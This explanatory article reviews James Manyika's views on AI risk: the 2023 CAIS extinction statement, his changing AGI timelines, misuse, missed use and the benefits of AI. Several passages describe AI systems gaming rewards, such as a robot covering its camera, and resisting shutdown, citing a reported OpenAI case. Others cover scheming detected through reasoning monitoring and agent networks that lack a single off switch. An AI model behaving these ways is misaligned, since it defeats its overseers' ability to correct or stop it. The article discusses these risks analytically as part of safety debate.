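# James Manyika on AI risk and the 2023 extinction statement

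## Manyika and the statement he signed

James Manyika is a Zimbabwean-American computer scientist and business executive, and a senior vice president of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, on the risk that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Since then, he has argued that AI will do a great deal of good, that it will not wipe out jobs on the scale some of its makers predict, and that people who go without it also face a risk. Whether these positions are consistent depends partly on his views and partly on the statement's exact wording, which is weaker than many reports suggested.

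### From neural networks to Google

Manyika came to AI as an undergraduate at the University of Zimbabwe. A visiting researcher from Canada, who had worked in the circle of the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, suggested that for his thesis he build an artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. That work became his first published paper, in 1993, he told the journalist Casey Newton in a May 2026 Platformer interview, *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*. The subject was out of fashion, and at Oxford, where he was a Rhodes scholar, his advisers warned him not to bring it up "because no one will take you seriously", he told De Vynck, who profiled him for *The Washington Post* in 2023.

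Manyika's Oxford doctorate was in AI and robotics. His 1993 thesis, *An information-theoretic approach to data fusion and sensor management*, is about how a vehicle with several sensors can combine their readings and decide what each sensor should look at next. He treated the two tasks as one problem and scored each option by the information it was expected to yield. The sensors then chose among the options through a procedure similar to bargaining, with no central controller. On a test vehicle called OxNav, the method located the vehicle much faster than earlier published work had. He therefore has real technical training, though it is thirty years old and not closely related to the large language models behind the present debate.

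After working as a visiting scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where he contributed to the Pathfinder mission to Mars, Manyika moved into consulting. He spent more than twenty-five years at McKinsey & Company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *James Manyika*, and for thirteen of them he led the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's economic research arm. There he co-wrote *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, a study of automation and employment that he still cites. He told Newton that as a computer scientist he expects the technology to move very quickly, but as a labour economist he expects the economy to follow more slowly.

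Google hired Manyika in January 2022 as its first senior vice president of technology and society, reporting to chief executive Sundar Pichai (TechAfrica News, *James Manyika appointed as Google's first VP of Technology and Society*, 2022). De Vynck described the post as part ambassador and part internal strategist. Manyika took Google's message to academics, journalists and officials, and explained to Google's executives how their technology was affecting the outside world.

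Manyika's job grew in April 2023, a month before he signed. Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Hassabis was to lead work on the company's most capable general AI systems. Manyika took over the rest of Google Research, whose fields Pichai and Hassabis listed for employees in *Google DeepMind* as algorithms, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI. When he signed, Manyika therefore headed a large research organisation with a formal responsibility for AI's effects, but not the group building Google's most powerful models.

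That division still holds. Scientific American's *James Manyika*, an interview from June 2026, gives his current title as senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society at Google and Alphabet. Google Research works on machine learning, computer science, quantum computing and the natural sciences, while Google Labs builds and tests experimental AI products. He also oversees the technology and society team, which studies the wider consequences of systems such as Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and develops the company's strategy for them. According to XPRIZE's *Dr. James Manyika*, he oversees groups for learning and sustainability as well. Koray Kavukcuoglu is in charge of developing Gemini itself, and took over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

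### The sentence and its signatories

CAIS published its Statement on AI Risk (the "CAIS statement") on 30 May 2023. The full text is: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, first proposed the statement.

In its introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said that experts, journalists and policymakers were already discussing many risks from AI, but that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. CAIS wanted a short text that would make this easier. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously, which means that people know this and know that the others know it too. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet because they think colleagues would find the worry absurd.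 A public list of names shows them that other experts take it seriously. A signature is enough for that purpose, and CAIS published no reasons beside the names.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. No leader of Meta signed.

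There is good evidence that Manyika signed the statement. His name is fourteenth on CAIS's list of signatories, with a title that matches the job he had held since April 2023. CAIS checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and De Vynck separately reported that Manyika signed shortly after Google's developer conference that May. Four other senior figures from Google and Google DeepMind are the most relevant to his case.

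| Signatory | Title on the CAIS list | Category on the list |
|---|---|---|
| James Manyika | SVP, Research, Technology and Society, Google-Alphabet | AI Scientists |
| Demis Hassabis | CEO, Google DeepMind | AI Scientists |
| Shane Legg | Chief AGI Scientist and Co-Founder, Google DeepMind | AI Scientists |
| Lila Ibrahim | COO, Google DeepMind | Other Notable Figures |
| Marian Croak | Vice president at Google's centre for responsible AI and human-centred technology | Other Notable Figures |

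Two of these titles are out of date. Hassabis is now chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and Ibrahim is Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer. CAIS listed Joseph Sifakis, a computer science professor and Turing Award winner, under "Other Notable Figures", so Manyika's place among the scientists probably reflects his training and his post more than any judgement of his research. Google DeepMind researchers David Silver and Ian Goodfellow also signed. All of them signed as individuals, and Google did not sign as a company.

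### What a signature commits him to

Signing the CAIS statement means accepting that AI could cause human extinction, that the chance is large enough to be worth reducing, and that reducing it should be a global priority. That is a substantial belief, since many computer scientists in 2023 thought AI-caused extinction was science fiction.

The statement lists AI risk "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. A signatory could agree with that without thinking the risks equally likely or equally destructive, just as a town can include both floods and fires in its emergency plan without thinking them equal. CAIS went further in the headline of its press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and De Vynck described the signatories as placing the risk "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, also called in the press release for the same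 level of effort that the world had given to nuclear war, but the signatories did not sign his remarks.

The sentence is also about extinction alone. Existential risk is a broader term that includes extinction and permanent damage to humanity's future, such as a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

The statement gives no probability of extinction, so its signatories could honestly sign it despite their different estimates. Asked for her own estimate in 2026, Ibrahim answered "It's not zero" and called anything more precise a guess (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Hinton has put the odds at 10% to 20% within three decades. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

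The statement also gives no timeline. Much of the argument about extinction concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and Hassabis told his staff in August 2026 that he believes AGI is close. But someone who expects AGI in fifty years could have signed alongside him, as could someone who thinks AGI is irrelevant because a narrower system might be enough to help somebody build a terrible weapon.

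That last possibility matters most for understanding Manyika's position, because the sentence he signed leaves the cause open. One possible cause is misuse, where a person, group, company or government deliberately uses AI to do harm. Another is control risk, where an AI system acts against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop it. CAIS's eight categories of danger covered both, including chemical weapons designed with AI and artificial minds that evolve beyond human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The two risks call for different remedies. Alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend and value, is the main technical answer to control risk. It is a much less complete answer to misuse, because a system that does what its user intends offers no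 protection against a user who intends a massacre. We cannot tell from a signature alone whether a signatory fears misuse, control risk or both.

The statement also proposes no policy. Hendrycks defended its brevity to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, saying that a longer text can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details". He hoped the sentence would prompt others to think about policies. An open letter of March 2023, whose signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had asked for a six-month pause in developing AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Executives of the leading AI companies did not sign it. The CAIS statement asked for no pause, and several of those executives signed it, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had criticised the March letter for lacking technical nuance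 about where a pause was needed.

The CAIS statement is hard to contradict. Manyika can build, praise and sell AI, and oppose a pause, without contradicting it. He would contradict it if he held that extinction from AI is not a serious possibility, or that reducing the risk deserves no special effort.

### The objections of 2023

One complaint was that the statement was vague. Meyer argued in *Fortune* on the day of publication that the lack of detail must have attracted people like Altman, because the sentence advertised how powerful their technology was and required nothing that might limit their options later. In March, before the statement existed, Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant had similarly written that for someone in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves a marketing strategy. An essay in Undark argued that AI scientists, too, can make their work look important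 by warning that it might end the human race. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a political motive, noting that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculating that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times added that social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then gained a say when legislators wrote them.

This objection affects how much weight a signature should carry as evidence, not whether AI could cause extinction, since a warning can serve the interests of the person who gives it and still be true. It applies to some signatories more than others. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner with no AI to sell, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. The objection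 has real force for Manyika, who, like Altman and Hassabis, worked for a company that stood to gain if the public believed its products were powerful.

Other critics thought the statement misdirected attention. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote on Twitter that people should worry about the "real harms" corporations were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Meyer named propaganda and the perpetuation of bias as existing dangers. The essay in Undark predicted that efforts to prevent extinction would amount to vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost very little compared with undoing AI's effects on labour, inequality and the environment.

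Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'", according to a CNN report carried by WRAL TechWire. He thought it reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. He was right logically, since people can care about both biased algorithms and extinction. Bender's worry was more practical. Legislators and newspapers have limited attention, and the statement may have drawn some of it away from present harms. In his reply, Hendrycks addressed neither whether this happened nor the marketing charge.

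Kriti Sharma, chief product officer for legal technology at Thomson Reuters, responded more mildly. She told Meyer that the signatories were right to recognise the risks, but she wanted equal attention for what AI could do for people with poor access to courts and health care. Hers is the 2023 reaction closest to the position Manyika has taken since.

### His reasons

Manyika does not appear to have explained in public why he signed. De Vynck reported the signature and, in the next lines, quoted him calling AI "an amazing, powerful, transformational technology" and acknowledging that "bad things could happen", but gave no reason for his decision. Newton came close to the subject three years later, when he introduced the interview by summing up the AI industry's message to Americans as "first we'll take your job, and eventually we might kill you". The published conversation then dealt at length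 with jobs.

Ibrahim, by contrast, has returned to the statement, telling Royle in 2026 that it would still "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". That she and Manyika share an employer doesn't show that he shares her reasons. His own remarks have been about the risk rather than the statement. He was most direct in a Bloomberg interview, where he said that any risk of an existential crisis has to be taken seriously, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (October 2026).

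## Extinction and loss of control

That remark was the latest version of an argument Manyika made in 2021, while he still ran the McKinsey Global Institute. He said then that the danger depended on how near AGI was. His public position on that has since changed a great deal, though his argument is nearly the same.

### A distant risk

Manyika set out his early view on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology and later organised the March 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. Most of the episode, *James Manyika on Global Economic and Technological Trends*, is about jobs, wages and growth. The host, Lucas Perry, first asked him what the world's most important problems were. Manyika named climate change, inequality and uneven development, then added geopolitics and technology, where he had privacy and disinformation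 in mind. He called climate change "an existential challenge", but did not discuss whether AI might be one too until Perry asked, more than an hour into the episode.

Manyika said the answer depended on how close the field was to AGI or to superhuman AI, and he didn't think it was close. He had already explained that nobody had worked out how to make machines reason about cause and effect. Machines were good at the fast recognition that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, but they couldn't do the slow, deliberate thinking he called System 2. Manyika also listed higher-level cognition, learning how to learn, and transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned on one task to do another. He found the progress of large language models "breathtaking", but he thought too many of these problems were still unsolved.

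Manyika judged AGI "not close" because of the hard problems involved, but he declined to give a date because somebody might make a breakthrough within the next decade that overturned this judgement. Some of his friends in the field thought that existing methods would get most of the way and that AGI was ten or twenty years off. Martin Ford had interviewed Manyika and others for the book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), and Manyika recalled that the interviewees' guesses about AGI ran from 2029, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date, to about 500 years away. If experts disagree that widely, nobody should be confident that AGI is near or that it is far off.

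Manyika was "not super worried" about existential dangers "any time soon", meaning the kind the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written about. But he called them "non-zero probability concerns" and said people should "invest all effort" in them. He probably meant serious effort, since literally all effort would be odd for a problem that did not much worry him. Serious effort makes sense for a danger that is remote and very large.

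### Why start early

Manyika's case for starting early is spread over several answers in the podcast. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People may be unable to undo the arrival of AGI, or the harm it does.
2. If so, society may be unable to make AGI safe by trial and error, as it did with earlier technologies.
3. The probability of an existential catastrophe is above zero.
4. Therefore people should work on preventing one now, even if AGI is a long way off.

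Manyika's argument depends mostly on his point about trial and error. With most technologies, he said, people try a few experiments, fix what fails and do better the next time. Engineers learned to build safe boilers partly by studying the ones that exploded. This works only if the people learning survive the failures. If the failure is an AI system that nobody can stop, there may be no next time, so the safety work has to come first. This also explains why he would not wait for the danger to look more likely, since the clearest evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

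Manyika compared AI to climate change, though he warned that such comparisons are risky. Carbon dioxide is easy to put into the air and very hard to take out, and AI on its way to AGI might be similarly hard to reverse. But warming builds up over decades and scientists can measure it along the way, whereas a loss of control over AI might come with little warning.

Climate change also shows that people can have plenty of warning and still not act. Manyika blamed this partly on incentives, since polluters had paid almost nothing for the carbon they released. When Perry asked whether society would treat AI the same way, Manyika said he worried about it. He said companies would have overwhelming reasons to deploy AI quickly, many of them good, and might neglect the side effects in the rush. He listed bias, inequality and the effect on jobs as side effects, but not loss of control, although the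 same incentives would apply to it.

Trial and error might work, since AI companies release new models often and can learn something about the next from the faults of each. If capabilities grow in small steps, a weak system that resists correction might give a useful warning about stronger ones. But a system too weak to evade its overseers may behave well only because it has no alternative, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a more capable successor would act. Manyika did not go into this dispute. His argument requires only that trial and error might fail, which seems hard to deny. He did mention another obstacle to learning from failure. It is fairly easy to detect the use of a nuclear or chemical weapon and find out who was responsible, but both are much harder with AI.

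Part of the work Manyika wanted was technical, and some of it concerned narrow systems that already existed. One of his examples was the corruption of rewards and goals. Developers often train a system by giving it a numerical reward for good behaviour, and the system may find a way to collect the reward without doing what they wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when its camera detects no dirt could cover the camera instead of cleaning.

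Another was "catastrophic interference" between tasks and goals. This is a technical term for the way a neural network can abruptly lose its ability to do an old task when it trains on a new one. That would usually be a nuisance, but it becomes a safety problem if the new training erases a restraint that the developers had taught the system earlier, such as a habit of asking before it deletes files.

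Manyika treated alignment as partly a philosophical problem, because somebody has to decide which values a system should follow before anyone can check that it follows them. He praised the work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who proposed that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wanting to is evidence that it has misunderstood them. This bears on control risk and on Manyika's worry about irreversibility, because people can still undo their mistakes if a machine accepts correction.

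### One in a million

Manyika returned to the subject in December 2024, in an interview with the journalist Gillian Tett at Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute. Tett read out a question from an audience member, who cited a recent headline about an OpenAI model that had tried to avoid being shut down and asked whether the world was heading towards HAL, the computer that kills its crew in the film *2001*. Google had released Gemini 2.0 the day before, and Manyika had just praised its ability to take actions on a user's behalf.

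Manyika discussed "existential or control risks" last, after several other kinds of risk. He did not think the field was "anywhere close to anything like that", and he did not discuss the OpenAI case. But he said that if there was "any tiny chance", such as 0.0001%, people should already be working on the problem. He cited the precautionary principle, which holds that a possible grave harm justifies preventive action before anyone has proved it likely.

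Manyika used the 0.0001% figure to illustrate a point, not to estimate the risk. Taking it literally still shows how much his argument can support. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is the number who would die multiplied by the probability. Manyika did not do this calculation, but it is easy to repeat for other probabilities.

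| Chance of human extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive |
|---|---|
| 0.0001%, Manyika's illustration | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 10%, the low end of Hinton's range | 800 million |

Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, or about 8,000 expected deaths, would justify a good deal of work. A government willing to pay $1 million to save a life should be willing to pay $8 billion to remove the risk entirely, or $800 million to reduce it by a tenth. So Manyika would still be right that people should work on the problem now, provided the work has a reasonable chance of helping.

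The CAIS statement goes further than that by ranking extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments have recorded about seven million deaths from Covid-19, and the chance of another pandemic on that scale within a century is far higher than one in a million. Even a 1% chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people would mean a million expected deaths. If only present lives count, a risk of 8,000 expected deaths is too small to rank alongside these.

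It would belong there if the real probability were much higher: at about one in a thousand, the expected deaths from AI would roughly equal Covid-19's recorded toll. It might also belong there if future generations count. About 130 million people are born each year, so another million years at that rate would bring 130 trillion more people, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 130 million. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing people from ever existing is the same kind of loss as killing them, and anyone who thinks it is no loss will disregard this second calculation.

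On the podcast and at Chatham House, Manyika gave no estimate of his own and did not mention future generations. He relied on extinction being irreversible, but every death is irreversible. Extinction differs from other deaths because it leaves nobody to recover or have descendants, so his argument seems to depend on some concern for future people if it is to justify a high priority at very low odds.

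The precautionary principle does not fill this gap. Almost nothing has zero probability, so a rule that *any* chance of catastrophe calls for work now would cover many far-fetched dangers and give no way to rank them. It also doesn't settle which precaution to take. Someone could use it to argue for halting AI development altogether, or against a halt because delaying medical advances also risks grave harm. Manyika used it only to support working on the problem, which is reasonable, but how much work to do still depends on the probability of catastrophe, the cost of the work and its chance of success.

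### "As we near AGI"

On 16 September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI, with Manyika, Hassabis and Legg as its directors. The three co-wrote the opening essay, which the institute introduces on its front page with the words "As we near AGI".

*Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The essay's authors wrote that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". A French report, *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026), adds that they thought the technology still lacked consistency and creativity. They named cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns. They also named a possible loss of control over future systems that improve themselves, meaning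 AI that helps build more capable AI.

This is a large change from 2021, when Manyika placed AGI in the "long, long future". A joint essay is weaker evidence of one man's opinion than an interview, and Legg, who is also the institute's managing editor, has believed for much longer that AGI is near. But Manyika put his name to the essay, and the institute states that its essays reflect their authors' ideas, not Google's official view. That makes it hard to dismiss this one as a company position he was obliged to repeat.

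Some people in the industry went further that month. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "for me personally, I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined AGI or gave a test for it. Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to declare AGI achieved.

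In September 2026, people were therefore arguing about whether AGI had arrived or was merely close, and most of Manyika's 2021 reasons for thinking it distant were no longer persuasive. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark which the AGI Society discusses, puts an AI agent into unfamiliar environments without instructions in words. The agent has to explore, infer the goal, model how the environment works and plan. This requires several of the abilities on Manyika's list, including causal reasoning, deliberate thought and applying old learning in new settings. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the software that the testers use for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

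None of this proves that Manyika was wrong at Chatham House. He said there that the field was nowhere near existential or control risks, which is a different claim from saying that it was nowhere near AGI, because a very capable system could remain under control. But he would then need a separate reason to think the danger was distant, such as evidence that oversight methods were keeping up with the systems, and he gave none. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, his reason had been that AGI was far off. Someone who accepts that reasoning and now expects AGI soon should be more worried than before.

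His tone in October 2026 suggests that he may be. He told Bloomberg that "the dangers have always been real", and in the remarks Kanchwala quotes from the interview, he gives no assurance that they are far off. This fits the CAIS statement better than his 2024 answer did. At the institute's launch, he had also told Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, that he did not see how anyone could approach safety one country at a time. That would follow if a loss of control were irreversible, since one country's carelessness would also harm countries that had been careful.

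### A society of agents

A week after the launch, the institute published *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay about what form AGI might take. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) write that AGI may arrive through societies of AI agents that can do more together than any one model can, and not as a single general-purpose mind. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions. Because major transitions in the history of life, from the first many-celled organisms to human culture, have been highly social, they expect the next "intelligence explosion" to be social too.

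Mark Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, quotes some of the essay's detail in *Agent networks* (2026). By his account, the essay starts from the observation that the best agents today already divide their work among several models. What looks like one agent is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools that keeps re-forming as its circumstances change. On this view, a network's intelligence lies largely in its rules, procedures and feedback, much as a court's competence lies in its precedents as well as its judges. A well-organised group can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

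GPT-6 Astra's two scores give this some support, since a change in the surrounding software raised the model's result by 37 percentage points. However, the software only preserved the model's reasoning and did not organise a society of agents, so the scores are evidence that a model's abilities depend on its surroundings, but not that AGI will consist of many agents.

Neely credited the essay to Bratton and Agüera y Arcas and noted that another outlet had added Manyika, but the institute's page lists all three as authors. Manyika had previously written *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* with Agüera y Arcas, so there is no reason to think he was an author in name only.

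The authors write that people must learn to "orchestrate, govern, and live within" these networks. If a network's abilities lie in its rules and procedures, it makes sense to govern those. Neely agrees. The authors also hold that performance does not depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a mixed group fills a given role, which Neely accepts for the quality of the work but not for responsibility. He argues that a regulator cannot inspect an assembly that keeps re-forming, but can ask who designed the system that coordinates it, what that system is allowed to do, and who is responsible when it does something nobody intended. He wants a named person to be responsible for the whole assembly.

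The objection is sound but limited, and it is compatible with the essay's main thesis. Naming an owner gives a company a reason to be careful, but it does not enable the owner to stop a network that has gone wrong, which is the problem in control risk.

HAL was a single machine that its crew could at least try to disconnect, but a network of agents might have no single switch. Each agent could do what its user intended while the network as a whole did something nobody wanted, just as individually sensible traders can cause a market crash. A network would also be harder to monitor. In another of the DeepMind Institute essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping a model's written reasoning readable so that people can check it for scheming and deception. That is a promising way to monitor one model, but a harm that arises between many agents might not appear in the reasoning of any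 of them.

A network also has advantages, because people can limit what each agent may do, watch the messages between agents, and remove one without shutting down the rest. If AGI develops gradually out of such networks, there may be more room for trial and error than Manyika feared in 2021. That room would shrink if businesses and governments came to depend on the networks before anyone understood them well. Switching them off might then be possible but extremely expensive, and his comparison with fossil fuels would fit better than when he first made it.

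## Misuse, missed use and jobs

Manyika listed the dangers of AI at Chatham House in December 2024 and mentioned loss of control last. He began with performance risk, his term for harm from systems that are inaccurate or unsafe or that make things up, and said that these faults were becoming less common. He then mentioned misapplication and misuse together, though they differ in intent. A hospital that uses a diagnostic tool on children when its makers tested it only on adults is misapplying it with good intentions, whereas a fraudster who clones somebody's voice is misusing AI. Next he turned to "complex changes to society", such as changes to education and work, which could be for better or worse.

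He had named most of these risks two years earlier. Robison (2022) reports in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* that, at a Fortune conference in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he cited AI's effect on labour markets, technology that does not work as expected, and deliberate misuse. The article does not mention extinction, though Manyika signed the CAIS statement less than six months later. He had probably not changed his mind in between, since he already took such dangers seriously when Perry asked about them in 2021. He also told Newton that he tends to describe the possibilities to doomers and the risks to optimists.

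Experts seem to share Manyika's order of concern, at least for the near future. In a May 2024 poll for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which he co-chaired, 348 AI experts from 68 countries said which harms they expected to grow within 18 months. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body's report, states that 75% were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in armed conflict and 72% about malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems acting on their own in unintended ways, though that risk could rank higher over a longer period, such as 20 years.

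### Who might misuse AI

Manyika's possible bad actors include "two people in a garage", terrorist organisations, companies and governments. A safeguard against one may be useless against another. An AI company can close suspicious accounts and train its model to refuse dangerous requests, which might stop the two people in the garage. But it can do little about a government that trains its own models, and its safeguards don't help if the company itself is the bad actor.

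At Chatham House, Manyika's only specific example of misuse was deepfakes. He had given a longer list on the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2021. There he treated deepfakes and disinformation as present problems, then imagined future AI that could persuade or manipulate people, detect lies, interfere with signals intelligence or break codes. He also mentioned autonomous weapons. Code-breaking is a concern because much encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but an ordinary computer would take impossibly long to recover them from the product. An AI system that found a shortcut could expose bank records and state secrets.

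Manyika argues that AI misuse is harder to detect and attribute than a nuclear or chemical attack. Deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish, and arms-control treaties depend on inspectors noticing a breach. A government may be unsure who ran a disinformation campaign, or whether there was one at all. If he is right, AI misuse lacks two of the restraints that have helped control nuclear weapons.

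Still, deepfakes and disinformation are not plausible causes of extinction by themselves. An engineered disease is a more plausible one, and he touched on it in May 2026 when he told Newton, while discussing Google's work in genomics, that "we still need to be very thoughtful about the potential bio risks". He didn't say what the risks were or how large. He also named biological risks as a present concern in the DeepMind Institute essay he co-wrote four months later. So his remarks include a way misuse could lead to the catastrophe in the CAIS statement, but he has said very little about it.

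### The harm of not using AI

Missed use is harm from not using AI where it would have helped. Manyika says that when Western members of the UN body talked about misapplication and misuse, colleagues from the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) insisted on adding missed use as a third "miss". The body's final report defines missed uses as "failing to take advantage of and share AI-related benefits", whether because people distrust the technology or because they lack the skills, equipment or governance to use it.

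Manyika's example was tuberculosis. He said that in most of the world 30 to 40% of people with the disease go undiagnosed because their communities lack the resources. He also said Google had worked on an AI diagnostic tool in Zambia and India. His figure is too high for the world as a whole. The World Health Organization (WHO) reported in November 2025 that 8.3 million people were newly diagnosed and treated in 2024, about 78% of those who fell ill. That leaves about 22%, though the share may well be higher in some countries.

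Even 22% is about 2.3 million people a year. If an AI tool could find one in ten of them, and clinics could then treat them, failing to use it would leave about 230,000 people a year untreated, many of them infecting others. Nobody would have misused anything, and the harm would not appear in any list of AI incidents.

The calculation depends on the clinics having drugs and staff, which AI does not supply. It also concerns a narrow tool that already exists, so it is a strong reason to get that tool to more clinics but a much weaker reason to build more powerful general systems sooner.

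When people tell Manyika that AI isn't good enough, he asks "compared to what?" He told Platformer that an AI system might be worse than Stanford's hospital, which he can reach from his home in San Francisco, but still much better than the care available in a county without an oncologist. He made the same argument about driverless cars, saying that Waymo, Google's sister company, had an incident rate 30 times better than a typical human driver's, though he did not say which incidents he was counting.

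It is right to ask what the alternative to an AI tool is, but the answer is not always "nothing". A health ministry with a fixed budget should compare the tool with the nurses or laboratory that the same money would pay for. A bad tool can also be worse than nothing if it tells a sick person that they are well. Manyika raised another difficulty when he discussed bias in 2021. He said that a prejudiced interviewer spoils one hiring decision, but an algorithm with the same bias could spoil decisions for hundreds of millions of people. A system can therefore perform better than the average human and still be more dangerous in one respect, because it may make the same mistake everywhere at once.

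### Checking the benefits

Hassabis and Manyika argued in a February 2026 Fortune article that AI research is "improving people's lives today" in areas including health, food security and crisis response. Manyika's favourite examples are flood forecasting, cancer screening and AlphaFold.

At Chatham House, Manyika said that Google's flood forecasts covered more than 100 countries and about 700 million people. By June 2026 he was telling Scientific American that they covered over two billion people in more than 150 countries, and he told Newton that they gave six or more days' notice. These are Google's own figures for coverage, and they don't show how many people received a warning or how many moved to safety because of it.

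Manyika told Newton that a year-long study of over 200,000 patients in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), published in *Nature*, had shown that AI could make breast screening more accurate and detect cancer earlier. He got some details slightly wrong. The research covered 175,000 women and appeared as two papers in *Nature Cancer*, a different journal, as O'Hare reported for Imperial College London.

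The first paper, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms and used 39 months of follow-up to see who had cancer. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers, or 9.33 per 1,000 women, while the first human reader caught 43.7%, or 7.54 per 1,000. The AI wrongly flagged 5.7% of the women without cancer, compared with 4.8% for the reader. It also caught a quarter of the "interval" cancers, which come to light between screenings.

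The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 current cases in London. It flagged more women for recall than the human readers did, even after the researchers adjusted it. In *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, Matias and Shetty (2026) write for Google that AI is not a "plug-and-play" solution and that its results in this trial did not affect anyone's care. The old scans are good evidence that AI could find some cancers earlier, but no woman in the London trial was diagnosed earlier because of it.

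The benefit is likely to be modest. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* finds that replacing one or both human readers with AI would be cost-effective, although the gains in accuracy are "relatively small" and might shrink in routine practice. Manyika's question is useful here because Britain has 29% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, so without AI, patients at some hospitals would wait longer for a human reader.

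AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that won Hassabis and John Jumper a Nobel Prize, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Manyika told Newton that a scientist might once have spent three or four years working out a single shape in a laboratory, and can now look it up and start from there. Business Today's *James Manyika Tells How AI Is Compressing Centuries Of Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives his figures as over 200 million structures and 3.5 million researchers, up from the 2.3 million researchers he had mentioned in December 2024. The number of users shows that scientists find the database worth consulting, but not how many treatments have come from it, and new drugs take many years to develop.

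Manyika concedes that most people will never realize such benefits come from AI. When they get a flood alert on their phone, for example, they will credit whoever sent it.

### Who gains from the idea

Google sells AI, so it benefits when people count not using AI as a harm. A drug company that listed "untreated patients" among the dangers of medicine would invite suspicion for the same reason. The idea is also easy to apply too broadly, because even sensible hesitation looks like missed use to someone who assumes the product would have worked.

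The best reply is that the worry did not start with Google. By Manyika's account, it came from Global South members of the UN body. Members served in a personal capacity, and their report lists "underuse of AI" as an economic risk, directly above "overuse of AI". The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns that without investment in skills and infrastructure those countries "risk being left behind". People there also seem less hostile to the technology. Manyika described the Global South as "a little bit more optimistic" about AI than the West (Capelouto, 2026, *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says*).

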